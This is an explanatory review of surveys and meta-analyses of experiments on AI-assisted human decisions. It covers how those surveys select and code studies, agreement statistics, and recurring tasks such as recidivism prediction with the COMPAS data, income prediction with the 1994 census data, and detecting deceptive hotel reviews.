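# Surveys of experiments on human-AI decision making: tasks, AI assistance, outcome measures and comparability

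## Experiments on AI-assisted decisions and the surveys that catalogue them

In human-AI decision making, a person makes a decision with help from an AI system and is free to ignore that help. For example, a loan officer might see a predicted risk of default before deciding whether to approve an application, or a doctor might read a scan alongside a model's analysis of it. In fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice, safety, ethical and legal concerns weigh against full automation, but people working without help can be slow and inaccurate. To test whether people decide better with AI help, researchers recruit participants, give them a series of cases, vary what the AI system displays, and compare the decisions.

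Since 2021, other researchers have published structured reviews of these experiments. Several are design-space surveys, in which the reviewers classify the studies' design choices but do not pool their results. A survey's corpus is the set of studies it covers, and coding means assigning each study to categories, such as task domain or outcome measure.

### A typical trial

For *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an experiment in a format that recurs, with variations, across the field. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to guess whether real American adults from 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year.

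On each trial, the participant sees a table with eight facts about one person. One profile describes a married white man of 50 with a private-sector job in management, a 40-hour week and a value of 10 for years of education. Next to each fact, the table shows how many people in ten with that attribute earn above the income threshold, such as 5 for the management job and 2 for the education value. The participant makes a first guess. The screen then shows the model's prediction and, for some participants, its confidence, stated as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people. If the guess and the prediction agree, the software records that answer as final; otherwise, the participant picks one. The participant then learns whether the guess and the prediction were each right.

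Participants received a base payment of $3, plus 5 cents for each correct final answer and minus 2 cents for each wrong one. Each participant did 20 practice trials and then 40 that counted, in about half an hour.

Participants' first guesses were right 65% of the time, and the model's predictions were right 75% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary test data was 84%, but the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence, which gave participants more hard cases than a random sample would have. The average bonus was $1.16. If only the 40 main trials counted toward the bonus, that corresponds to 28 correct final answers, or 70%, and a participant who always took the model's answer would have earned about $1.30.

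Human augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy means that a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. These figures would show augmentation but not synergy, because the person with AI reaches 70%, compared with 65% for the person alone and 75% for the AI alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether showing participants the model's confidence score helped. Participants who saw the score went with the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. A second experiment, with only nine new participants, replaced the confidence score with an explanation, a bar chart of how far each attribute pushed the prediction towards a high or a low income. The researchers found no significant effect on behaviour or accuracy relative to showing the prediction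 alone.

### The choices behind the trial

Almost everything in that trial could have been otherwise, and the categories in the surveys are largely names for the alternatives.

The decision task is the judgement a participant has to make, here a guess about income. The ground truth is the recorded answer against which researchers score the decision, here the income in the census file. Guessing income is a discovery task, meaning that its ground truth comes from events outside human judgement. If participants had named the object in a photograph instead, the ground truth would have been a human judgement and the task an emulation task. If researchers had asked them to predict the model's output, it would have been a proxy task, which stands in for the real decision.

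Mechanical Turk workers are not experts on income, so Zhang and colleagues tried to compensate with the practice trials and the column of frequencies. The bonus was meant to give participants a reason to care about the answer. Paying for accurate final decisions remains common enough that *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment on incentives, treats it as the traditional arrangement and the baseline against which it compares a scheme that rewards independent effort.

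The AI was a working model. Many researchers instead run a Wizard of Oz study, in which they write or simulate the AI's output themselves and so control when it errs. The AI's accuracy relative to the participants' also matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive text, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%. With a gap that wide, any display that makes people accept more of the advice will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

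An AI assistance element is anything the system gives the decision maker, such as a prediction, a confidence score, an explanation, or control over the process. The first experiment varied whether participants saw the prediction, whether they saw the confidence score, and whether the model had access to marital status, the most informative attribute. Participants whose model lacked marital status knew that they had this information and the model did not. Crossing the three factors gave eight conditions, with nine randomly assigned participants in each.

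The interaction pattern is the order in which the person and the AI act, and who starts each step. Here the person guessed before seeing the advice. An equally natural design shows the advice together with the case, so the participant never forms a separate opinion. Participants who did not see the prediction had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without knowing its answer, which is a more unusual arrangement.

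A construct is what a measure is meant to capture, and the two constructs that cause most of the trouble in this literature are trust and reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the AI's advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Zhang and colleagues wrote of "trust" but measured behaviour, in two ways. For participants who saw the prediction, the switch percentage was the share of disagreements in which the participant adopted the model's answer. The agreement percentage was the share of all trials in which the final answer matched the model's. The two percentages can differ widely, and a paper could report either one as trust. If a participant's first guess matches the model's on 30 trials out of 40, and the participant switches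 to the model's answer on 4 of the other 10, the switch percentage is 40 and the agreement percentage is 85.

### Classifying designs and pooling results

A design-space survey differs from a meta-analysis, although both begin by searching the literature and tabulating studies. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many experiments to estimate the average size of an effect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) did this for over 100 experimental studies of people working with AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger meta-analysis, used AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers.

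Experiments report their results in different units, such as percentages correct, minutes or ratings, so the first step is to convert each result to an effect size, a difference between conditions on a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g. In its usual form, for two separate groups of participants,

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right)\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of the two groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of people in them, and $s$ their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. The bracket is a small correction, because without it small samples exaggerate the difference. If 36 people with AI average 70% correct, 36 people without it average 65%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g comes to about 0.49. Where a lower score is better, as with completion times, the analysts reverse the sign.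 They then combine the effect sizes with a statistical model that allows the true effect to differ from one experiment to the next.

Calculating g requires a comparison group of people working alone and a report that gives standard deviations or a way to calculate them, so experiments without these cannot be included. *AutoAnalysis* also excluded experiments that measured only the subjective experience of using the system, along with Wizard of Oz studies and studies of simple predictive models, because it was about generative AI. These criteria would exclude the income experiment.

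A design-space survey can include nearly all of that material, because it needs only a description of what each study did. It sorts the studies into categories and lists or counts them under each, which cannot show whether explanations improve decisions. A meta-analysis pools results into an average, which can obscure differences in what the experiments measured. Vaccaro and colleagues write that putting gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make those gains equivalent in practice. They also code every experiment for features such as task type and collaboration process, to see which features are associated with larger effects. A meta-analysis therefore depends on classification as well, and any flaws in the categories affect its results.

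### Why the surveys appeared

Two options for each of the six choices above would give 64 different experiments, and in practice researchers have many more than two. This variety matters more as the field grows. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, plotted the number of papers that Google Scholar returned for "human-AI interaction" and "human-AI decision making" and described dramatic growth over five years. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, assembled a corpus of papers going back to 2005, 66% of which were from the last five years.

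The papers were also scattered across venues. Lai and colleagues searched conferences on human-computer interaction, on fairness and accountability, and on natural language processing, and remarked that researchers in these communities ask different questions and use different methods. Of the 83 papers Vereschak and colleagues included, 11 came from the main conference on human-robot interaction, 11 from the one on intelligent user interfaces, and others from conferences on car interfaces and autonomous agents. A researcher who followed only one of these venues could easily miss relevant experiments in the others.

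The communities also lacked a shared vocabulary. Lai and colleagues use the term human-AI decision making, while others write of human-AI interaction, collaboration or teaming. Vereschak and colleagues found various names for the AI itself, including "automated decision aid", "intelligent assistant" and "classifier". Terms are still used loosely. For *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of experiments on human-AI teams, the reviewers selected 261 papers by screening titles and keywords. Many of these papers used the phrase "human-AI teams" only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the set-up further. Only 57 involved an experimental design, and four of those experiments contained no AI.

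In the first two surveys, Lai and colleagues tried to map the whole experimental design, while Vereschak and colleagues followed trust through every stage of an experiment. Later reviews have mostly examined a single design choice more closely. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) is about the choice of task. It finds no standard way to compare, say, trust in a system that predicts reoffending with trust in one that recommends films, and proposes comparing tasks by their complexity. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examines the order of events and finds no common vocabulary for describing it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) covers what participants earn, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) covers the measurement of reliance, which it treats as separate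 from trust.

| Review | Date | Corpus | What the reviewers code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vereschak and colleagues | October 2021 | 83 papers | Definitions of trust, participants, task, procedure, trust measures and their analysis |
| Lai and colleagues | Preprint December 2021, conference version 2023 | Over 80 papers (over 100 in the preprint's abstract) | Decision tasks, AI models and assistance elements, evaluation metrics |
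| Salimzadeh and colleagues | June 2023 | 127 papers | Task complexity, risk, knowledge required, reason for choosing the task, proxy or actual task |
| Gomez and colleagues | January 2025 | 105 papers | Interaction patterns, domain, task, expertise, AI system |
| Kaur and colleagues | January 2026 | 97 papers | Base pay, bonuses, and how papers describe them |
| Raees and Papangelis | April 2026 | 22 papers | Views of appropriate reliance, reliance metrics, order of advice, interventions, experimental design |

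The preprint by Lai and colleagues gives both corpus sizes, the higher in its abstract and the lower in its account of the method. The lower figure is probably closer to the number of papers actually coded, since Kaur and colleagues later found 81 studies on the list that the team had put online. The official record of *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* shows that the team changed the subtitle for the conference version, from "A Survey of Empirical Studies" to one that begins "An Overview of Design Space".

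The surveys are not independent. Kaur and colleagues screened all 81 of that survey's studies for their own corpus, and Gomez and colleagues adapted its list of application domains. When two of the surveys report the same pattern, their agreement may partly come from shared papers or borrowed categories.

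## How the surveys select and code studies

Lai and colleagues found their papers mainly by going through conference proceedings. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez and colleagues ran keyword searches in databases. The two teams also defined the scope of the subject differently, so some well-known experiments appear in only one corpus.

### Searching by hand

Lai and colleagues began with papers they already knew, then looked through the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of seven conferences: three on human-computer interaction, one on fairness and accountability, and three on natural language processing. They left out general AI conferences such as AAAI and NeurIPS because few papers there include experiments with people. Such papers are also rare at natural language processing conferences, but the team had the expertise to examine all the papers from those.

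They then checked the references of each relevant paper and the papers that cited it. The corpus therefore includes work from outside the seven conferences, such as a 2015 experiment from a psychology journal in which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast how US states rank by number of airline passengers.

The search produced over 130 papers. All five authors reviewed the list together and removed papers they judged out of scope, which left over 80. The abstract of the 2023 conference version still gives the preprint's figure of over 100 and does not explain the difference.

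A person reading proceedings can recognise a relevant experiment whatever its authors call it, which helps in a field without a shared vocabulary, but nobody else can repeat the search exactly. Lai and colleagues do not say how many papers they looked at, or which rule each of the about 50 discarded papers failed.

### Searching by keyword

Gomez and colleagues searched five databases for papers from 2013 to June 2023. Four cover computing and engineering or science in general, and the fifth, PubMed, covers medicine. The search terms had four parts: the use of AI, human-AI interaction or collaboration, decision making, and interaction design.

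The search returned 3,770 records, of which 358 were duplicates. Two authors screened the remaining 3,412. They rejected 2,893 based on title and abstract and another 363 after reading the full text, which left 156 for data extraction. The team removed 51 more during extraction, leaving 105 papers, about 3% of those screened.

In the last cut, the team removed 51 papers that had already passed full-text screening, because closer reading showed that they did not involve an actual AI-assisted decision. A third of the papers that reached extraction therefore failed the survey's most basic requirement. Evidently it is hard to tell whether an experiment contains a decision, even from the full paper.

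### Which papers the rules admit

Both teams required an empirical study with human participants, and both excluded work aimed at improving the model. Beyond that, their rules differ considerably.

| Type of study | Lai and colleagues | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measures only perceptions, such as fairness or satisfaction | Admitted | Excluded |
| Uses only a proxy task, such as guessing the AI's output | No stated rule | Excluded |
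| Involves games | Excluded | Excluded, unless a decision task is presented as a game |
| Involves physical robots | No stated rule | Excluded |
| Does not show the interface participants used | No stated rule | Excluded |
| Is shorter than eight pages or not peer-reviewed | No stated rule | Excluded |

Most of these differences follow from each team's aims. Gomez and colleagues were studying interaction patterns, so they needed studies with a complete decision and a visible interface. Lai and colleagues were cataloguing evaluation metrics as well as tasks, so they could include a study that only asks people whether an algorithm seems fair, because it still contributes a metric.

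A 2018 paper by Reuben Binns and colleagues on perceptions of justice in algorithmic decisions shows the effect of the first rule. Participants judged how just an algorithm's decisions were, but did not make the decisions themselves. Lai and colleagues list the paper under five decision tasks, and it is their only source for four of them: job promotion, re-routing passengers from overbooked flights, freezing bank accounts and pricing car insurance. A reader of the table could easily conclude that researchers have tested AI assistance on all four. Gomez and colleagues do not list the paper, and their rules would exclude it.

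Both surveys include a 2020 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on whether proxy tasks mislead researchers. The paper contains one experiment with a proxy task and another in which participants make real decisions about the fat content of meals. Its row in the supplement to *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* describes only participants who see a prediction and then decide. That survey excludes proxy tasks, so it kept the paper but left out the proxy-task experiment.

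The written rules do not explain every omission. Ben Green and Yiling Chen published two experiments in 2019 in which participants used an algorithm's score to assess the risk posed by criminal defendants. Both are in Lai and colleagues' list but missing from the Gomez list, even though participants made complete assessments on a screen. Most likely, the keyword search did not return the papers, which call the arrangement "algorithm-in-the-loop" decision making. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed work that did not explicitly mention interaction design.

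Survey teams also do not always apply their rules as a reader would expect. Lai and colleagues exclude gaming, yet their table includes chess, a quiz game, a word-guessing game and a drawing game. They may have meant to exclude only studies of play for its own sake, but they did not write the rule that way.

### How venues and search terms shape the corpus

Gomez and colleagues assign 26 of their 108 decision tasks (24%) to healthcare. They attribute this partly to the medical database they searched, which they included because they were particularly interested in healthcare, and they warn that adding libraries from other specialised fields might change the proportions. Law accounts for only six of their tasks, and they searched no legal database.

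In the corpus of Lai and colleagues, the healthcare row cites eight of over 80 papers, or about one in ten, compared with 24% in the later Gomez survey. Growing interest in medical AI cannot explain most of this gap, because the share is still about double among the Gomez survey's older papers. Of its 105 papers, 43 date from 2021 or earlier, and 9 of those (21%) are filed under healthcare. The numbers are small and the surveys' inclusion rules differ, but the result fits the Gomez team's own explanation. The 24% is not a reliable measure of how much of the field's attention goes to medicine.

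Search terms can have an even larger effect. Zhe and Vartiainen (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Decision-Making*, reviewed work on decisions in organisations. They searched two databases with a string that required a term for AI, a phrase for decision making, and either "human-AI" or "HAI". The search found 154 articles, and reference lists added 25. After screening, 77 remained. The search would have missed a paper that described "users" taking "algorithmic advice" but used neither "human-AI" nor "HAI".

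*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* searched for a single phrase, "human AI team", with any ending, then excluded papers on human-AI collaboration, which it considered a similar but distinct topic. Lai and colleagues treat "collaboration" and "teaming" as generic names for the same thing. The team review could therefore include one experiment and exclude another with an identical procedure because their authors used different terms.

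Selecting papers by what they measure also affects which designs appear. Raees and Papangelis searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, from 2018 onwards and kept only the 22 papers that used objective metrics of appropriate reliance. In those papers they counted 20 uses of a sequential protocol, where the person answers before seeing the advice, and 4 of a concurrent one, where the person sees the advice with the case. Gomez and colleagues, who did not select by metric, found the reverse, with 67 sequences in which the advice came with the case and 28 in which the person answered first. Many reliance metrics compare a person's answers before and after advice, so researchers who use them have to collect an answer before showing the advice. Sequential designs therefore predominate in Raees and Papangelis's review at least partly because of how they chose the papers.

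Omissions can also pass from one survey to the next. Kaur and colleagues relied on Lai and colleagues' list for the literature up to 2021, reasoning that its inclusion criteria were broader than their own. They then searched six conferences, four of which Lai and colleagues had already searched, and found 86 more candidates. If Lai and colleagues missed a relevant paper from before 2022, such as one in a medical journal, it had little chance of entering the second corpus.

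### Turning a paper into codes

After selecting their papers, Lai and colleagues coded them in two rounds. In the first, one author recorded each paper's decision task, AI model and assistance elements, and evaluation metrics in a spreadsheet. In the second, each author reviewed the initial codes for one of these three design choices, and the team merged similar codes and grouped related ones, for example by sorting tasks into domains. The whole team met regularly to discuss ambiguous cases until everyone agreed.

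Gomez and colleagues drew up an extraction template before they began. It had fields for the domain, the task, the expertise required and the type of AI. They described the interaction with a small set of actions, such as "predict" (produce a solution to the task), "display" (show supporting information), "decide" (settle the final answer after receiving assistance) and "delegate" (keep the decision or hand it over). Coders listed the actions of the person and the AI in order. If different experimental conditions produced different orders, they recorded each one separately, so 105 papers yielded 131 sequences. The team counted the patterns with an automated search over these sequences and checked the results by hand.

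The row for Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment in the Gomez supplement shows which details the survey's coding keeps. The domain is finance and business, the task is income prediction, and the required expertise is "no expertise". The AI's actions are "predict" and "display", and the participant's are "predict", "decide" and "delegate". The survey assigns the paper to two patterns, one for participants who saw the model's prediction and one for those who did not. The row has no field for recording that the cases were selected to be artificially hard or that each condition had nine participants.

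Some of these fields, such as whether participants looked at images or text, require little interpretation. Others require a lot, and the coders seem to have judged some of them inconsistently. In the supplement, house price estimation is coded as requiring expertise in one paper but not in three others. Loan assessment is coded as requiring expertise in one paper but not in another. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is coded as requiring expertise in the two papers where it is the only task, but not in the two where it appears beside a second task. Detecting fake hotel reviews is coded in one row as a "labeling" task that needs no expertise, and in another as a "generic" task of superhuman difficulty.

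Some of this variation may be legitimate. One version of a house price task might give participants much more guidance than another, and two tasks in the same paper had to share a single code. But the template defines expertise as what a person needs to complete the task successfully, so similar tasks should usually get the same code. A few doubtful rows would not meaningfully change a difference as large as 67 sequences against 28. They matter more for small categories and for comparisons between tasks that need experts and tasks that don't.

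### Consensus and measured agreement

Both teams settled difficult cases by discussion. This is a sensible way to build a classification, because there are no fixed categories at the start. By arguing over an ambiguous paper, a team often finds a vague definition that it can then improve. But discussion leaves no record of how often people disagreed beforehand, so an outsider cannot tell whether another team would have assigned the same codes.

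Having one person extract the data also has a practical weakness. Lai and colleagues say that the other authors reviewed the codes in the second round, but a reviewer who sees only a spreadsheet will not notice a measure that the first reader overlooked. Small errors can survive even a careful process. For example, the preprint's summary table lists one medical paper as a study of cancer image classification, while the text describes it as a study of chest X-rays.

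The usual alternative is independent double coding. Two people code the same papers without consulting each other, calculate how well they agree, and only then discuss the differences. The most common statistic is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

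The correction for chance matters a lot when most decisions go the same way. Gomez and colleagues rejected about 85% of records at the title and abstract stage. Two people who each rejected 85% of the records at random would agree on about 74% of them. If two real screeners agreed on 90%, kappa would be only about 0.61.

Reviewers in neighbouring fields do report agreement between raters. Two researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 338 papers for *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of robots that approach groups of people, and reached a kappa of 0.812 before resolving their disagreements. Three researchers working on *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in humanlike agents, reached 0.61 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, then met to settle the conflicts. Both teams also used consensus, but readers can judge from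 the kappa values how much the researchers disagreed beforehand.

Raters can disagree a lot about which papers are relevant. For *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people rated the relevance of 280 papers, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.310. If they had instead discussed the papers until they agreed, the resulting list would not have shown how much their judgements had differed.

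Kappa can also understate agreement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, pairs of annotators judged whether points made by human reviewers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of 568 points, yet kappa was 0.12. These figures imply chance agreement of about 83%, which is what one would expect if the annotators called roughly nine in ten points correct. When so few points are marked incorrect, a small share of disagreements pulls kappa close to zero. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.81 on the same data. A survey that reports agreement should therefore give the raw percentage and the frequency of each category alongside kappa.

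Three surveys of AI-assisted decisions, by Lai and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues, and Zhe and Vartiainen, describe their methods but give no agreement statistic. Gomez and colleagues say that two authors coded "independently", but the two had divided the papers between them. One author then checked all the records for consistency, which is useful but doesn't produce the two separate codings of each paper needed to calculate kappa. For *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, the first author screened the papers alone after agreeing on the criteria with the co-author. Vaccaro and colleagues report high inter-rater reliability for their meta-analysis, based on a second AI agent's review of random samples of the first agents' work.

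Publishing the codes is a partial substitute. Readers can see the inconsistencies over house prices and hotel reviews only because Gomez and colleagues released a row for every paper. Raees and Papangelis put their review protocol and coding in a public repository, and their corpus has only 22 papers, so another team could recode them all and calculate the missing figure.

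## Recurring tasks such as recidivism, income and deception prediction

Researchers have studied many different decision tasks, most of them in only a few experiments. The table of tasks in the preprint by Lai and colleagues contains 61 tasks from 73 papers, counting recidivism and bail as one task, and 43 of the tasks appear in only one paper. These include playing chess, diagnosing balance disorders and counting the jellybeans in a picture.

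Participants make predictions about bail or recidivism (committing another crime after an earlier one) in 11 papers, predict a person's income in four, and try to tell deceptive text from genuine text in three. Two papers cover two of these tasks each, so the total is 16 papers, or 22% of those in the table.

These counts are approximate. The survey's table of AI models cites three papers on predicting recidivism that its table of tasks leaves out, and its text cites a fifth paper for the income task. The deception count may be one too high, because Gomez and colleagues list what appears to be one of the three deception papers but code its tasks as predicting recidivism and professions only.

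Deception also has only three papers in the table, the same number as loan approval, students' performance and the sentiment of reviews. All three deception papers come from groups that include Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, two of the survey's authors, so at the time of the survey mostly one team was studying the task. Other researchers have since taken it up, and two papers from 2023 in the Gomez corpus use fake reviews.

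### Recidivism and bail

The best-known data for recidivism prediction come from an investigation of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that courts in several US states have used to assess defendants. COMPAS gives separate scores for the risk of recidivism, violent recidivism and failure to appear in court. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) explains that each score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counting as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The recidivism score predicts reoffending over the next two years.

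In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica assembled records of people from Broward County, Florida, who had a COMPAS assessment after an arrest in 2013 or 2014. The data cover 7,214 defendants, according to *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021). They include each person's race, sex, age, number of earlier offences, degree of charge and COMPAS score, and whether the person reoffended within two years. ProPublica reported that COMPAS overstated the risk of black defendants more often than that of white defendants (45% against 23%, according to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025)). ProPublica then published the data on GitHub.

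Lai and colleagues name two other popular sources, both older. One covers recidivism in North Carolina in 1978 and 1980, and the other covers felony defendants in large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Studies of "recidivism prediction" can therefore involve defendants from different places, decades and stages of the legal process.

A participant usually sees a few facts about one defendant. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers read short descriptions of 50 defendants, with details such as the number of previous convictions. They estimated each defendant's chance of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Some participants saw an algorithm's estimate after every answer and could revise their own. Others saw it only when a second model predicted that the algorithm would be more accurate than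 they were. In another condition, the researchers used the known outcomes to show the advice only when the algorithm was actually more accurate, which would be impossible in practice.

Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) used yes-or-no answers instead in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*. They had predictions from 20 Mechanical Turk workers for each of 1,000 defendants, in one version with the defendant's race and in another without it. On average, 80% of the 20 workers agreed about a defendant, well above the minimum possible majority of 50%. This doesn't show that the workers were right, because they could all share the same mistaken idea of what a repeat offender looks like. To compare the workers with COMPAS, the researchers halved the number of "yes" answers, so that 8 out of 20 became a score of 4.

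### One name for several questions

The 11 papers on recidivism and bail differ in what they ask participants to predict:

| Question | Form of answer | Papers in Lai and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a rearrest within two years of the most recent crime? | Yes or no | 3 |
| Will the person reoffend before bail? | Yes or no | 1 |
| Will there be a rearrest for a violent crime within two years? | Yes or no | 2 |
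| Will the person reoffend at any time? | Yes or no | 2 |
| How likely is a crime or a missed court date if the court releases the defendant before trial? | 0% to 100% in steps of 10% | The same 2 as for violent crime |
| Will the court grant bail, or which of four outcomes will follow? | Yes or no, or one of four | 3 |

The four bail outcomes are no problem, failure to appear, a non-violent crime and a violent crime. The survey lists both the violent-crime question and the 10% scale under the same two papers by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. It also describes these papers as not defining the task as a yes-or-no prediction, so the two descriptions conflict and one is probably a coding error.

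The differences affect how hard the task is. Suppose that 40 in 100 defendants face another arrest within two years, but only 10 in 100 face one for a violent crime. A participant who always answers "no" will be right 60% of the time on the general question and 90% of the time on the violent one, without reading any profiles. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four.

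When participants predict whether a court will grant bail, the correct answer is what the judge decided. They are therefore predicting a human judgement, as in an emulation task, rather than the defendant's later behaviour. A participant who answers "no bail" because they correctly expect the defendant to commit a crime on release gets the answer wrong if the judge granted bail.

The form of the answer matters as much as its content. A standard way to score a probability is

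$$S = 1 - (q - y)^2$$

where $q$ is the participant's answer as a fraction, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a participant answers 30% for a defendant who does face another arrest, the score is $1 - (0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.51$. If the researchers had required a yes or no, the same belief would have become a "no", which is simply wrong and scores 0.

Over many defendants the two formats reward different things. If the true chance of the event is $p$, the average score for answering $q$ is

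$$E[S] = 1 - p(1 - p) - (q - p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so participants do best by reporting the true chance. If ten defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest and three are rearrested, a participant who answers 30% for all ten averages 0.79, and one who answers 0% averages 0.70. On a yes-or-no question, both participants would answer "no" for all ten and get 70%, so their scores would be the same despite their different estimates.

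A participant with no idea can answer 50% every time and score 0.75 regardless of the outcomes. An average score of 0.75 in one paper therefore indicates no skill, while 75% accuracy in another may be quite good. A reader who compares the two papers because both are about "recidivism prediction" could easily misjudge which participants did better.

A probability scale also captures smaller effects of advice than a yes-or-no question does. If the AI's estimate moves a participant from 30% to 40%, the scale records the change, but the yes-or-no answer is still "no". Lai and colleagues suggest that the finer scale could make it harder for people to assess and use the model's output. Answering in 10% steps has little effect on participants' scores. Rounding shifts an answer by at most 5 percentage points, which lowers the average score of someone who knows the true chance by at most 0.0025.

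Participants in the laboratory tasks only make a prediction, whereas a judge must also weigh the possible harms of each choice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial with judges at first court hearings, where the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A risk assessment gave the judge three scores, for failure to appear, new crime and new violent crime. A fixed formula combined these with other information, such as the local authorities' resources and their tolerance for misbehaviour, into a recommendation. The judge's choice did not settle whether a defendant went free, since some defendants paid the cash bail, and others with a signature bond stayed in jail because another authority had asked to hold them.

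### Criticism of the COMPAS data

The COMPAS data files have known errors. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept a disproportionate share of recidivists in its processed data, and that researchers had used the files without checking them closely. Participants who practice on cases from these files will learn that defendants reoffend more often than they actually do.

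The file also does not clearly show whether a defendant was in jail or free before trial, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a review of data that fairness researchers use. Anyone who wants to estimate what would have happened under a different decision has to make subjective choices to fill the gap.

A deeper problem is that the outcome label in COMPAS may not validly measure what it is meant to measure. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises this objection by Bao and colleagues, who also argue that no reliable ground truth exists to correct the label. Courts want to know whether a person will commit a crime, but records show only whether the authorities caught the person. If one area has more police than another, two people who behave identically can get different labels. Bao and colleagues also point to errors in how the data record race, racial bias in the other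 attributes, and bias in which cases have labels.

These critics were mainly concerned with fairness algorithms, but the problem also affects experiments with people. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which advice was wrong, and they use the labels to decide. If a participant rejects a "low risk" prediction for someone who later commits a crime without being caught, the participant is right but is scored as having rejected good advice. A comparison between two displays may still be informative if the bias in the labels affects every experimental condition equally. A claim that a display makes people's judgements of defendants fairer or more accurate is much harder to defend.

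### Income and the $50,000 line

The income task uses the Adult data set, an extract from the 1994 US census in a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. It describes 48,842 people by 14 attributes. Zhang and colleagues showed participants the eight attributes that a model ranked as most important. The data record income only as above or below $50,000, so researchers cannot use them to score participants' estimates of income in dollars.

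Participants' first guesses in that experiment averaged 65%, and only 14 of the 72 participants scored below 60%. The average in the follow-up experiment was 63%. These guesses were "unaided" in a limited sense, since participants had practice trials and the column of frequencies, but they also faced extra hard cases. Someone without the practice or the frequencies might do worse, or might do better on an ordinary sample.

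Lai and colleagues call the $50,000 figure outdated and somewhat arbitrary given inflation. US consumer prices have more than doubled since 1994, so a participant who thinks in terms of current salaries will place too many people above $50,000. Practice with feedback or the column of frequencies can correct this. Without either, some of the participants' errors would come from applying today's wages to a 1994 census, and an AI trained on that census would have an advantage that has little to do with judging people's circumstances.

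"Income prediction" also covers more than one question. Lai and colleagues classify two of their four income papers as using forward simulation, a proxy task in which participants guess the model's output for a new case. A participant who learns how the model behaves, including its mistakes, can guess its output perfectly and still be wrong about what people earned.

### Genuine and deceptive hotel reviews

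The data for the deception task come from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011). The researchers wanted fake reviews that readers could not easily spot. Since nobody labels such reviews when they are posted, the researchers commissioned their own. They paid 400 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to write a glowing review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Each worker was asked to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a convincing review that seemed to come from a guest. Workers spent about eight minutes on average, but nearly 12% submitted in under a minute. The researchers suspect that some of them had started writing before formally accepting the job.

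To get genuine reviews, Ott and colleagues collected all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They removed reviews that had fewer than five stars, were not in English, were very short or came from first-time reviewers, whose reviews they thought were more likely to be fake. They then selected 400 of the remaining 2,124 that were similar in length to the fakes. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) describes how the team later added 400 genuine and 400 fake negative reviews, for a total of 1,600.

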